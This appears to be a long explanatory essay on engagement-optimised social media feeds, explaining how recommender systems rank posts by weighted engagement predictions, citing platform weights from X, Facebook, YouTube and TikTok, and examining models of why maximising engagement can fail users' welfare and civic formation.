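# Engagement-optimised feeds: how they shape users' behaviour, and whether they fail to form citizens

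## What is an engagement-optimised feed, and what is civic formation?

An engagement-optimised feed is a scrolling list of posts or videos that software orders by predicting what each person will click, reply to, share or watch. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X all work largely this way. Civic formation is how people gain, through practice and teaching, the knowledge, habits and dispositions they need to take part in self-government. A common criticism of the large platforms is that their feeds train people as users and fail to form them as citizens. Meta (2026), which owns Facebook and Instagram, counted 3.60 billion daily users across its apps in June 2026, although that figure includes its messaging services.

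### The basic terms

A recommender system is software that chooses which few items from a large stock to show a person, and in what order. A music app uses one when it opens on a row of albums the listener never asked for. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, contrast this with search, which needs a query, so nobody can search for a news event they haven't heard of. A feed is a scrolling list of items. On TikTok, a recommender system fills the feed with videos that appear one after another. A simple rule can also fill a feed. For example, a chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first.

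Engagement means recorded actions on an item, such as clicking, liking, replying, sharing or watching. *How Platform Recommenders Work*, by Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, also counts "dwell time", the seconds a person spends looking at an item, so someone who slows down over a photograph of a car crash and taps nothing has still engaged with it. Feeds are engagement-optimised to varying degrees because, according to the same paper, no real platform optimises for engagement alone. Platforms also rank suspected junk news lower, for instance, and break up runs of similar posts.

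Companies also measure use over longer periods. Time on platform is the number of minutes a person spends in an app, and retention is whether they come back over later days or months. One can be high while the other is low, since someone can spend a whole evening in an app and delete it the next morning. TikTok treats both as key metrics, according to *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by a working group of academics and former industry staff.

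A profile is a record of a person's past behaviour, or a learned numerical summary of it, that the system uses to predict what they will do next. If someone watches bread videos to the end and skips football, their profile holds that pattern even if they never listed baking as an interest. Profiles grow quickly. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan estimates that a person who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves records on more than half a million videos.

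The distinction between stated and revealed preference matters most for the arguments that follow. A person's stated preference is what they say they want when asked, and their revealed preference is what an observer infers they want from what they do. If a man says in a survey that he would like more local news, but then watches an hour of kitchen accident videos, his stated preference is for local news and his revealed preference is for the videos.

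In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), the US District Court for the District of Columbia had to choose between evidence of what users say and evidence of what they do. The competition regulator argued that Meta had let its apps get worse, citing surveys of unhappy users and a shortage of posts from friends. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC's Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms* reports that the court attributed the survey answers mainly to the tone of press coverage. The court saw the move towards strangers' videos as a response to what consumers prefer. But in a 2018 note that Moehring and colleagues quote, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content".

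### From following to ranking

Early social media feeds worked like a newspaper subscription, in that users chose accounts and saw what those accounts posted. In the 2000s neither Facebook nor Twitter had a button for sharing other people's posts. Once the companies added one, a post could spread from friend to friend and reach people who had never heard of its author. In his Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan treats this as a separate stage, in which the network of users determined what spread.

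Platforms then added ranking by software. By 2010 Facebook was sorting posts with EdgeRank, a hand-written formula that weighed how close the user seemed to the poster, the type of post and its age. The result was still roughly chronological. Facebook soon replaced the formula with machine-learning models that predict each user's reactions from past behaviour. YouTube had been ranking videos by the chance of a click, which filled the site with clickbait thumbnails, and in 2012 it switched to expected watch time. Twitter did not introduce ranking until 2016. That year Instagram reported that its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds, so the order largely determined which posts they saw. In 2018 Facebook began giving weight to what it called "meaningful social interactions", hoping to bring friends and family back to the top.

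TikTok's main feed, the For You page, largely does without friends. It chooses videos by predicted interest, whether or not the viewer follows the people who made them. The US District Court for the District of Columbia found that people spend more than 70% of their TikTok time on the For You page. Meta copied the format as Reels, which it added to Instagram in 2020 and Facebook in 2021. By January 2025, Americans were spending 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time on content from friends.

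### Why attention is the thing to maximise

Facebook and Instagram have never charged for their standard service. Meta took in $60.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and $59.4 billion of it, nearly 98%, came from advertising. The company auctions advertising places in each user's feed, so the longer a person scrolls, the more places it can sell. Moehring and colleagues add that more engagement also yields better data for targeting advertisements, and that the extra income strengthens the incentive to seek engagement. The companies also reward product teams for showing short-term rises in use.

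The trial record shows that advertisements reduce the time people spend on Facebook, and that Meta adjusts the number each person sees according to how that person reacts. When Facebook withheld all advertisements from a small group of users, they spent 7% more time on the platform. European regulators require Meta to offer versions without advertisements, which it sells for €5.99 a month on the web and €7.99 in the apps. The US District Court for the District of Columbia heard that fewer than 0.01% of users had accepted the offer.

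Companies also have reasons other than advertising to optimise for engagement. Subscription services have a similar interest in keeping users because, as Stray and colleagues note, their income depends on retention. There is also an engineering reason, which is that a company may want loyal and contented users but has no good way to measure how a single post affects their loyalty or contentment, whereas it can immediately record whether someone tapped. Narayanan describes engagement as an attractive proxy for these higher goals because every post shown produces a result the system can learn from.

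### What civic formation involves

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civic Education* defines its subject broadly, as all the processes that affect people's beliefs, commitments, capabilities and actions as members of a community. These processes can be unintentional or harmful. The entry's examples include families, governments, religions and mass media, though most people associate forming citizens with school. On this definition, a feed can form citizens, well or badly, even if no one at the company intends it to.

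Educators usually divide what a citizen needs into knowledge, skills and dispositions. The Education Commission of the States' *Just Exactly What Is Civic Education?* and the Institute for Citizens & Scholars' *Civic Learning Lexicon* both use this division. "Habits" is a better word than "skills" for studying feeds, since a person may know how to check a claim but never do it.

Knowledge of public affairs covers how government works and what it is currently deciding, such as who sets the local school budget or what a proposed law would change. Habits are what people do without much thought when a public question comes up, such as listening to the other side at a meeting or opening an article before sharing it. (A platform can record a share as engagement even if the sharer hasn't read the article.) Dispositions are settled attitudes, such as tolerating disagreement and accepting defeat in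 a vote.

These components can develop separately. *Refocusing Civic Education* reviews evidence that ordinary civics courses sometimes raise political knowledge, especially among disadvantaged pupils, but do not produce people who take part in governing together. One old explanation is that people learn to take part by doing it. Alexis de Tocqueville, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wrote that "town meetings are to liberty what primary schools are to science." If so, a feed could leave people well informed but with little practice in governing together, which a quiz on current affairs would not measure.

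A platform counts a user as a success if they use the product, as shown by the measures above, such as engagement, minutes and return visits. What the user chooses is mostly their own affair, and they can skip a dull video. A citizen, by contrast, shares in decisions that bind other people. A juror has to sit through dull testimony because someone else will live with the verdict, and nobody would judge the juror by time spent in the courtroom. The same person is both a user and a citizen, and the two roles don't conflict by definition, so whether one crowds out the other is an empirical question.

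### Three claims that people run together

Complaints about engagement-optimised feeds tend to slide between three claims:

- Feeds fail to give people what they value.
- Feeds change what people do and want.
- Those changes make people worse citizens.

The complaint about value can be true even if a feed does not change its users. A woman might click on celebrity gossip every night for ten years and regret it each time, while her tastes and her voting stay the same. The complaint is about user welfare, meaning how well off the platform leaves its users by their own considered judgement. More engagement data cannot settle it, because the doubt is about whether engagement tracks that judgement. Other evidence is needed, such as users' answers to questions about particular posts. Answers to a survey about Facebook in general may reflect the week's headlines about Facebook, as the court suspected.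 Headlines are less likely to affect answers to "Is this item worth your time?", one of the example questions given by Moehring and colleagues.

Feeds can also change people who have no complaint. For example, someone might watch a video about owls, get more of them, buy binoculars and be happier for it. The feed has changed both what this person does and what they want. A change in wants caused by the recommender's choices is called induced preference shift. To establish either kind of change, researchers need to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Comparing users with each other is misleading, because the system builds profiles from what people already do, so those with extreme tastes will have extreme feeds even if the feed did not make them extreme. Comparing years is also unreliable. Public posting among friends has fallen since feeds began ranking posts, but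 the US District Court for the District of Columbia traced the change in Meta's apps to a mix of causes that included smartphones, group chats, cheap mobile data and outdated friend lists. The best solution is to assign people different rankings at random. Even then, a log of clicks shows only what people did with the items on offer. To show that they want something different, researchers have to look at what they choose once the feed is back to normal, or away from the app.

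The civic claim, as worded, requires some change to have taken place, but it doesn't require anyone to be dissatisfied. A man might enjoy his feed and defend the time he spends on it, yet have stopped following what his town council does. He considers himself better off, but the town has one fewer person monitoring its council. Stray and colleagues recognise this kind of conflict, observing that society may suffer from an exclusive focus on the well-being of individuals. A weaker version of the claim doesn't require the feed to change anyone. If a sixteen-year-old hasn't yet acquired the habit of checking a story, and her feed doesn't change that, she has missed some formation she might have had. This is a criticism only in comparison with a different feed, or another use of the evening, that would have taught her something.

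Studies of the civic claim must therefore measure users' knowledge, habits or dispositions, preferably outside the app, against a stated comparison. Judging the results also requires a standard of good citizenship, which no experiment can supply. For example, if a feed makes people angrier at the other party and more likely to vote, readers will disagree about whether it has made them better or worse citizens.

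Some of the supposed damage might not show up in individuals. Moehring and colleagues describe systemic harms as the product of feedback between recommender systems, users and institutions. Narayanan's example is that American politicians learned to be less civil because uncivil posts drew more attention. An experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand voters would miss this effect, because the politicians would keep posting as before to everyone else.

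## How does a feed turn past behaviour into a ranking?

On most large platforms, a short formula largely decides which posts a feed puts at the top, and politicians and publishers adapt to the result. The software predicts how likely a person is to like, reply to or share each post, multiplies each prediction by a weight the company has chosen, and adds up the results. Changing the weights can reverse the order of the posts even if the predictions stay the same.

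### From millions of posts to a few dozen

Predicting a person's reaction to every post would take far too much computing, so recommender systems narrow down the posts in stages. Thorburn and colleagues pieced together the usual sequence from company blogs, engineers' papers, press investigations and leaked documents. Automated filters first remove banned items, such as nudity or health misinformation, and flag some of the remaining items for a later stage to rank lower. Platforms typically do this filtering once for all users, but the later stages depend on the person.

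Candidate generation then narrows possibly millions of items to about 500 that the person might want. A feed of followed accounts can gather their new posts, along with highly ranked older ones that the person missed. A feed of strangers' posts needs another method, usually a smaller and less accurate version of the main ranking model. If the smaller model leaves out a post, the main model never scores it, however high that score would have been.

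The main model estimates how likely the user is to take each possible action on each candidate post. Engineers train it on records of past engagement and judge it by how accurately it predicts. If a woman has commented on 8 of the last 100 football posts she saw, a sensible first estimate of the chance that she will comment on the next one is 8%. Cunningham (2023) says in *Ranking by Engagement*, a note for the Integrity Institute, that the two most important predictors are often the rate at which this user has engaged with similar items and the rate at which other users have engaged with this one. More elaborate models help mainly when the platform has little history on the user or the post.

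The value model, described below, combines the probabilities into one score per post. Since it scores each post separately, the top of the list can fill up with similar posts, such as ten about the same scandal. A re-ranking stage then spreads them out. Instagram's Explore page penalises successive posts from the same author, and YouTube has experimented with a cap on how many similar videos can appear in a given stretch. A separate recommender system picks the advertisements shown between posts.

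As the person scrolls, the platform logs what they do with each post, including when they scroll past without reacting. It adds this data to their profile and uses it to train the next version of the model. Because the data covers only posts the person was shown, the platform learns little directly about how they would have reacted to the rest.

### The value model

In its simplest form the formula is:

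**score = sum of (weight × predicted probability)**

The sum includes every action the model predicts. If a like earns one point, a comment three and a share ten, the score can be read as the number of points the platform expects to earn by showing the post. The following invented example uses those weights to decide which of two posts ranks first.

| Post | Chance of a like (weight 1) | Chance of a comment (weight 3) | Chance of a share (weight 10) | Score |
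|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer on the city budget | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Angry clip from a council meeting | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.57 |

The explainer scores 0.06 + 0.03 + 0.10 = 0.19, and the clip scores 0.03 + 0.24 + 0.30 = 0.57. The clip ranks higher, with three times the explainer's score, even though this person is twice as likely to like the explainer.

Suppose the company stops counting comments and lowers the weight of a share to 1. The explainer then scores 0.07 and the clip 0.06, so the order reverses. Either change alone would leave the clip ahead, by 0.33 to 0.16 if comments don't count but shares keep their weight of 10, and by 0.30 to 0.10 if shares have a weight of 1 but comments keep their weight of 3. The predictions are the same in every case, so even perfectly accurate predictions would not determine which post should rank first.

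Only the ratios between weights affect the order. Doubling every weight doubles every score and leaves the list as it was.

Weights can also be negative. Thorburn and colleagues give the example of Instagram's "See Fewer Posts Like This" button, which signals disapproval. Suppose the company in the example adds such a button with a weight of −20, and the model predicts a 0.001 chance of a press for the explainer and 0.025 for the clip. The explainer's score drops to 0.17 and the clip's to 0.07, so the explainer now ranks higher. An unlikely action can therefore change the ranking if its weight is large enough. Penalties for suspected junk news are extra terms in the same sum.

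### The code behind X's For You feed

X has published more of its value model than most platforms. It put part of its ranking code on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company, then called Twitter. Social Media Today reports that the company withheld various elements and never updated the code, despite Musk's promises. On 10 January 2026 Musk pledged to release the new system's code within seven days and to release it again every four weeks. X's engineers announced the release on 20 January, according to PPC Land. The code is in a public repository run by SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok language models.

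X's engineers adapted the new ranking model, Phoenix, from Grok-1. It is a transformer, the kind of neural network that chatbots use. Just as a language model uses the preceding words to predict the next one, Phoenix uses the sequence of a user's past likes, replies and shares to predict what the user will do with a new post. In the documentation for its May 2026 release, X (2026) lists fifteen such predictions, including liking, replying, opening a photo, lingering on the post and following its author, as well as the negative actions of muting, blocking and reporting.

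X's engineers write that they have removed "every single hand-engineered feature" from the system. A hand-engineered feature is a signal that a person decides in advance to measure, such as how often two users reply to each other. Phoenix has to find such patterns in the history by itself.

Two components supply candidate posts. One stores recent posts in memory and supplies those from accounts the user follows. The other uses two linked neural networks to search the whole platform for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. One network turns the user's profile into a list of numbers, and the other turns each post into a list of the same length. The system multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the posts with the highest totals become candidates. Phoenix then scores the candidates from both components together. It compares each post with the user's history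 but not with the other candidates, so a post's score doesn't depend on which other posts are in the batch.

The January and May releases contained the formula but not the values of its weights. X had left them out "for security reasons", Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* reported in January. Someone reading the code could see that replies affected the ranking, but not whether a reply counted for more than a like, so they couldn't tell which post in the invented example above would come first.

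X published the new system's weights on 13 August 2026, when it added a configuration file with the values it uses in production, according to Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, lists the main weights: about 20 for copying a post's link to share it; about 5 each for replies, quotes and shares by direct message; about 4 for following the author; about 1 for a repost; and 0.5 for a like.

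A report has a weight of −234 and a like has a weight of 0.5, so many users wrongly concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August code written with the help of AI, explains that the weights multiply the probability that this particular viewer will report or like the post. The formula doesn't count other people's reports. Reports are also far rarer than likes. If a viewer has a 10% chance of liking a post and a 0.01% chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.05 to the score and the report subtracts about 0.02. X's engineers give rare actions large weights partly because their tiny probabilities would otherwise have almost no effect.

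Each second a user is predicted to spend looking at a post also adds 0.004 to its score. At face value, a post predicted to hold someone's attention for 30 seconds gains 0.12, more than it would gain from a 20% chance of a like. JOPR warns against treating this comparison as exact, because the contribution also depends on how the model scales its predictions.

### Rules that X applies after the sum

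X's engineers may have removed hand-made features from the prediction model, but they still adjust its scores with hand-set rules. JOPR found several in the August code:

- A post from an account the user doesn't follow keeps 75% of its score. Replies and reposts from followed accounts take the same cut.
- An author's first post keeps its full score, the second 62.5%, the third 43.75% and the fourth about 34%, down to a floor of 25%.
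- One little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers can move up to around the fifteenth place, which gives newcomers some exposure.
- If two people follow each other, the weight on a predicted reply to an original post rises from 5 to 20.

The last rule mainly helps posts that the user is likely to reply to. A friend's post gains 1.5 extra points if the chance of a reply is 10%, but only 0.015 if the chance is 0.1%, so a friend whose holiday photographs get no replies gains almost nothing.

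X selects 50 posts by score and shows 35. The other 15 are spares, because separate visibility checks remove some posts after the ranking. Those checks are stricter for posts from strangers than for posts from followed accounts, so a post can reach its author's followers and nobody else.

X keeps changing the weights it uses to rank posts. Mick, who goes through each release with an AI model, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight for pressing "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in December, while the weight for a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708. The penalty therefore fell from about 86 times the weight of a like to about 79 times, but it rose relative to the weight for copying a link, which stayed at 20.

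X has also begun to label posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. According to X, if a post has the reply label, the system leaves predicted replies out of its score. Mick could not confirm that X had switched on this exclusion, because one setting is missing from the public code. The labels address a weakness of any published formula, which is that some authors will write posts designed to get replies once they know how much a reply adds to the score.

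Even with the weights, nobody outside X can recompute a real feed, because the May release came with a small demonstration model and X has not published the trained parameters of the full one. X also didn't disclose in January which interactions it had trained the model on, or from what period, according to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*. Although outsiders can check what X rewards, they therefore can't tell whether the model predicts, for example, more replies for one party's posts than for another's.

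It is also uncertain how much a post's score affects the size of its audience. In 2023 Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. According to an analysis from the Knight First Amendment Institute, this does not necessarily mean two to four times the reach. A higher score puts a post in front of more people, whose reactions change later predictions, so the final effect could be smaller or larger than the multiplier. Only the company could run the experiment needed to measure it.

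### Earlier weights at Twitter and Facebook

Twitter's 2023 weights, tabulated by the software vendor PostEverywhere, show how much a company can change while keeping the same basic formula. A like had a weight of 0.5 and a repost 1, the same as in August 2026, but a reply had 13.5, compared with 5 now. A report had −369. The largest positive weight, 75, went to a reply that the post's author then engaged with, so the formula strongly favoured posts whose authors interacted with the people replying. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, by ernests, traces these numbers to a separate repository that Twitter used for training its models. In the main ranking code, every weight defaulted to zero.

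The best-documented change of weights is Facebook's in 2018, when it began to favour "meaningful social interactions". Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz of the Wall Street Journal reported the point values from internal documents in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (2021). A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text was worth 5, and a substantial comment or message was worth 30. Facebook then scaled the points according to how close the two people interacting were.

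Facebook's own researchers found that publishers and political parties were turning towards outrage and sensationalism because angry posts drew comments and reshares. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from about half negative to 80% negative, and told Facebook that the new ranking was the reason. This fits the scoring, since at 30 points to 1 a post that starts a quarrel can outrank one that many more people like.

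Facebook's emoji reactions provide a cleaner test, because the company changed one weight and observed the result. Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus describe the change in *Five Points for Anger, One for a 'Like'* (Washington Post, 2021). From 2017, every emoji reaction, including the angry face, counted five times as much as a like. In 2019, Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry faces were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, abuse or low-quality news. The company lowered the angry face's weight in steps, reaching zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and an internal document recorded no loss of activity.

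### Watch time at YouTube and TikTok

Video platforms give more weight to watch time than to clicks. In 2012 YouTube adopted expected watch time as its measure, which is the chance of a click multiplied by the minutes the user is expected to watch afterwards. Suppose a clickbait video has a 10% chance of a click and holds people for half a minute, while a repair tutorial has a 2% chance and holds them for ten minutes. The clickbait video's expected watch time is 0.05 minutes and the tutorial's is 0.2, so the tutorial ranks higher. Cunningham reports that after the change, clicks fell in the short term and retention rose in the long term.

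YouTube also made watch time a company-wide target. *Measure What Matters* (2018), by the investor John Doerr, describes the goal YouTube's managers set in 2012 of a billion hours of viewing a day, which they reached in 2016. Such a target can reward length over quality, because a three-hour video can earn more viewing time than a good ten-minute one. YouTube later added surveys in which viewers rate videos they have watched, to identify the viewing time they value.

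In *How TikTok Reads Your Mind* (2021), Ben Smith of the New York Times published a simplified version of TikTok's formula from a leaked internal document. It adds up four products: the chance of a like times the value of a like, the chance of a comment times its value, the expected playing time times its value, and the chance that the video is played times the value of a play. This is the same weighted sum as in the worked example, with one term in seconds. The leak did not include the values, so it reveals about as much as X's code did before August 2026. According to the document, the purpose was to add daily users through retention and time spent.

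### How companies choose the weights

Data on past clicks can't show whether a comment should count three times as much as a like, so companies set these weights mainly with A/B tests. They randomly assign some users a new set of weights, leave the rest on the old set, and compare how much the two groups use the product. According to Cunningham, executives care most about long-run retention, usually measured by the number of people who open the app on a given day, and would give up a good deal of engagement to increase it.

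Thorburn and colleagues cite Google and LinkedIn as companies that use software to find the weights that do best on one overriding measure, such as retention. Facebook has used different weights for different users. Companies may also have to revise the weights when a design changes. If Instagram enlarges the like button, for example, people press it more readily, so each like is a weaker sign of interest.

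Ranking by engagement has done well at retaining users. Cunningham reports that users with engagement-ranked feeds typically open the app on more days than users with chronological feeds (a single-digit percentage increase) and spend at least 10% more time in it. In Meta's 2020 experiments, three months of chronological ranking lowered time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram.

The length of a test can change the result. In 2018, Facebook tested a feed closer to chronological order. After ten days, time spent had fallen by only 3%, although interactions had fallen by about 20%. Time spent was still declining when the analysts posted their results, so a team that had stopped at ten days could have concluded that the ranking hardly mattered. The two experiments are not strictly comparable, since the 2018 feed kept some of the usual ranking rules.

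A platform that relied only on retention tests would demote some kinds of bad content but not others. Facebook demotes engagement bait and exaggerated headlines, and in most cases its experiments confirmed that this raised long-run retention. People click on such posts and then feel cheated. But Cunningham also found that retention often falls when platforms demote what he calls sensitive content, which includes abuse, hate speech and hyper-partisan politics. Platforms still demote some of this content, partly from a sense of duty and partly under pressure from advertisers, regulators and the press, and they accept a small loss of users.

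Meta has described its goals differently to different audiences. In July 2025 Zuckerberg told investors that better recommendations had raised time spent by 5% on Facebook and 6% on Instagram in a single quarter. In February 2026 he testified in a Los Angeles trial over whether Instagram and YouTube had harmed a young user. Reuters reported that the plaintiff's lawyer showed the jury emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Zuckerberg aimed to raise time spent by double-digit percentages. Zuckerberg answered that Meta used to have such goals but had since changed its approach.

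The two statements are compatible, because a company can stop giving its teams a target measured in minutes and still adopt whichever ranking does best in its tests. As Cunningham notes, most ranking changes move engagement and retention in the same direction, so it is hard to tell from the results which one a company is pursuing.

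## Why can learning from people's choices give them what they do not want?

Whether a company counts clicks, minutes or return visits, it assumes that users' choices show what they really want. This revealed-preference assumption is often reasonable. A shopper who tries four brands of coffee and then buys the same one every week for a year gives better evidence of which coffee they like than most questionnaires could. Relying on choices also spares a company from deciding what is good for people. Cunningham reports that hard-headed engineers at the platforms often make this argument and regard judging quality as paternalistic.

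In *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, Uğurel and Yabe (2026) list reasons why people's choices are imperfect evidence of their welfare. People give in to temptation, stick to habits when better options exist, and settle for something adequate when they have too much to think about. Following people's choices can still benefit them. Uğurel and Yabe cite a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, who found that personalised rankings left consumers substantially better off than a single bestseller list, although some gained much more than others.

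Learning from people's choices can fail even when they have perfect self-control, because they can't always judge quality when they choose. People can judge a joke on the spot, but not a factual claim. Cunningham compares ranking by engagement to selling apples by their looks alone, which would fill the shops with good-looking but bland apples. Suppose honest publishers run the catchiest headlines that are true, while dishonest ones run the catchiest they can invent. The catchiest headlines will then be false more often than the average headline. Readers learn to trust catchy headlines less, but they keep clicking because an intriguing one might still be true.

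A click also shows that a user preferred an item to the alternatives, but not by how much. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, 2024) found that optimising for engagement can deprive users of a lot of value even if they always choose the best item on offer. A passable thriller and a film someone remembers for years each get one click. A system that keeps recommending safe choices such as thrillers may never detect that a viewer loves Iranian cinema. Besbes suggests showing a few risky items beside the popular ones, which reduces engagement only slightly.

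### One user, two selves

Temptation is harder to deal with, because the user may regret the behaviour that the platform records as success. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps and kindly refills it, though the guest hoped someone would take it away. In their model the platform wants only to make its users happy, so greed cannot explain what goes wrong.

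Each user in the model has an impulsive self and a reflective self. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app in the first place, knowing how the impulsive self tends to behave. Four quantities determine the outcome:

- **Moreishness (p)** is the chance that an item pulls the user on to the next one automatically.
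- **Span (q)** is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still has something to gain from another.
- **Value (v)** is what an item is worth to the reflective self, on average, while that interest lasts.
- **The outside option (W)** is what the user could have gained by spending the same time elsewhere.

A session starts with the items the user wants, which number 1/(1 − q) on average and bring a net gain of v − W each. Then comes an overrun, in which the user has had enough but keeps going for another p/(1 − p) items on average. These bring nothing and cost W each. Adding the two parts gives:

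**average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)**

**average net value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)**

If the net value would be negative, the reflective self stays away and both quantities are zero. The platform can measure the length of a session but not its value. If p is zero and the value of each item stays the same, longer sessions mean happier users, and the revealed-preference assumption holds. If p is above zero, a long session may mean either that the user was interested or that they couldn't stop.

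Suppose a platform can fill a feed with one of two kinds of video, J or G. After each J video, the user is tempted into watching another with probability 0.9, so a session averages 10 videos. Each J video is worth −1 to the user, because it gives them nothing and takes up time worth 1. Each G video is worth +2, and the user is satisfied after 3. A session of J is therefore worth −10 on average, and a session of G is worth +6. A platform that maximises time spent picks J. Managers who cared only about their users would also pick J if they mistook time spent for happiness.

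A user who foresaw the −10 would never open a feed of J. But foresight doesn't fully protect people, as a variation on G shows. In this variation, each video has a value of 3, the outside option has a value of 1, the average number of wanted videos stays at 3, and the feed gradually becomes more moreish.

| Moreishness (p) | Wanted videos | Unwanted videos | Session length | Net value to the user |
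|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | +6 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | +5 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 4 | 7 | +2 |
| 0.857 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 0 |

If moreishness rises beyond its level in the last row, the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness varies, the setting with the longest sessions leaves the user with a net value of exactly zero. The company would see engagement rise with every change until one of its heaviest users suddenly deleted the account.

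In the model, a person's real preferences are those of their reflective self. The reflective self can value tempting items too, so the model is compatible with the view that an evening of mindless fun is worth having for its own sake.

### When longer sessions are a good sign

Tempting videos are often also more enjoyable. Suppose that in the example above, the value of a video rises by 0.3 each time moreishness rises by 0.1. Net value then climbs from +6 to a peak of +10, when moreishness is about 0.67 and a session lasts 5 videos. Up to that point, a platform that raises engagement helps its users. If it keeps raising engagement until sessions last about 17 videos, net value falls to zero.

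Engagement can also be misleading when nothing tempts the user. Someone who needs to fix a tap may watch ten rambling videos worth +0.5 each, for a total of +5, when three clear ones worth +2 each would have given them +6. According to Kleinberg and colleagues, whenever the most engaging content differs from the content that is best for users, it either is more moreish or holds their interest for longer while giving them less value per item. If nothing on offer is very moreish and all of it has about the same value, maximising engagement serves users nearly as well as maximising their welfare directly.

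So the same measure can work for one kind of content and fail for another, and session lengths alone don't show which kind a platform has. Changing the design can help to distinguish them. If an app interrupts the feed to suggest a break, people who are still interested will carry on, while those who have watched for longer than they wanted get a chance to leave. Many departures straight after the break would suggest that the content is moreish. Similarly, if autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

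Offering more options does not reliably solve this problem. If each thumbnail on a page has a 10% chance of tempting the impulsive self, a page of ten has a 65% chance that at least one will. As options are added, the reflective self has better ones to choose from but makes the choice less often. Kleinberg and colleagues found that the number of options that maximises engagement tends to be higher than the number that is best for the user, though they also constructed a case where it is lower.

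### Does measuring retention repair the error?

Retention is a better guide than session length because, in the model, the reflective self decides whether to come back. If two people use the feed in the table and one is busier, the time each video takes might be worth 2 to her and 1 to him. With one unwanted video per session, she gains 1 and he gains 5, so both keep visiting. With four unwanted videos, he still gains 2, but she would lose 5, so she quits. The average visitor's session rises from 4 videos to 7, but the number of visitors halves. A company would keep the change if it looked only at session length, but would reverse it if it counted visitors.

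But we can't tell from his visits how much he himself has lost, because he comes back at +2 just as he did at +5, and would still come back at +0.1. Retention therefore only sets a minimum for user welfare. A feed that is worse than people's alternatives will lose them, but one that is slightly better can keep them, even if it could have been much better.

Even this floor depends on people deciding to visit. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a video embedded in another site or app can reach someone who never chose to open the platform. J could win this way in practice if a friend's message contains the first video and the impulsive self then keeps watching. A notification could work in the same way, and the company would record the result as a return visit.

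The floor also depends on people predicting their own behaviour correctly. A man who opens an app every evening intending to stay two minutes, and stays an hour, has excellent retention even though he wrongly believes each time that tonight will be different. The model also leaves out habit, which Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge may play a major role in overuse.

Even a company that aims for retention needs engagement to rank individual posts, since it can't measure one post's effect on retention. Cunningham adds that platforms will give up a little measured retention for more engagement, because one person's likes and comments make the platform more attractive to everyone else.

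### Treating value as something hidden

A user who dislikes what the feed has learned could try to retrain it by ignoring tempting items. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models this effort by having a reflective self decide whether to start an item and an impulsive self decide how long to stay. In one example, a person wants calm music while working but also loves a distracting singer. Suppose she listens for 20 minutes when she starts the singer's music and 5 when she starts calm music. A system that maximises listening time will switch to calm music only if she turns the singer down more than three times in four. Each time she refuses, she gives up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later, so retraining is worthwhile to her only if she looks far enough ahead. Shirali found that users may need considerable foresight, but that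 they need much less if they can send the system a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click on a button that does nothing else for them.

Twitter had such a button, labelled "See less often". Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, used it to estimate how much different behaviours reveal about whether a user values an item. They borrowed their approach from the social sciences, where researchers infer qualities they can't observe directly, such as intelligence or quality of life, from signs they can observe. In their model, a user either values an item or doesn't, and the platform should rank items by the probability that the user values them, given everything the user did.

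To estimate that probability, they needed one behaviour whose meaning they were willing to assume, which they call an anchor. They assumed that nobody presses "See less often" on an item they value. The button can then be informative even if people rarely press it. Suppose that 4% of people who don't value a notification press the button, whether they only open the notification or also reply to it. If 1% of everyone who opens a notification presses the button, a quarter of them didn't value it, since 4% of a quarter is 1%. If only 0.2% of those who reply press it, 5% of them didn't value the notification. Replying is therefore stronger evidence of value than opening, and the platform can learn this without surveying its users.

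The calculation goes wrong if analysts take the pressing rate from people who only saw the notification in a list. People often open a notification to find out whether they want it, so those who open it are more likely to press the button. If the analysts used the 2% rate of people who had only seen it, they would conclude that half of the openers didn't value it. Milli and colleagues ran into this problem with real data. When their model ignored the link between opening and pressing, opening a notification appeared to lower the probability that the user valued it from an assumed 50% to 32%. When the model included the link, opening raised the probability to 65%.

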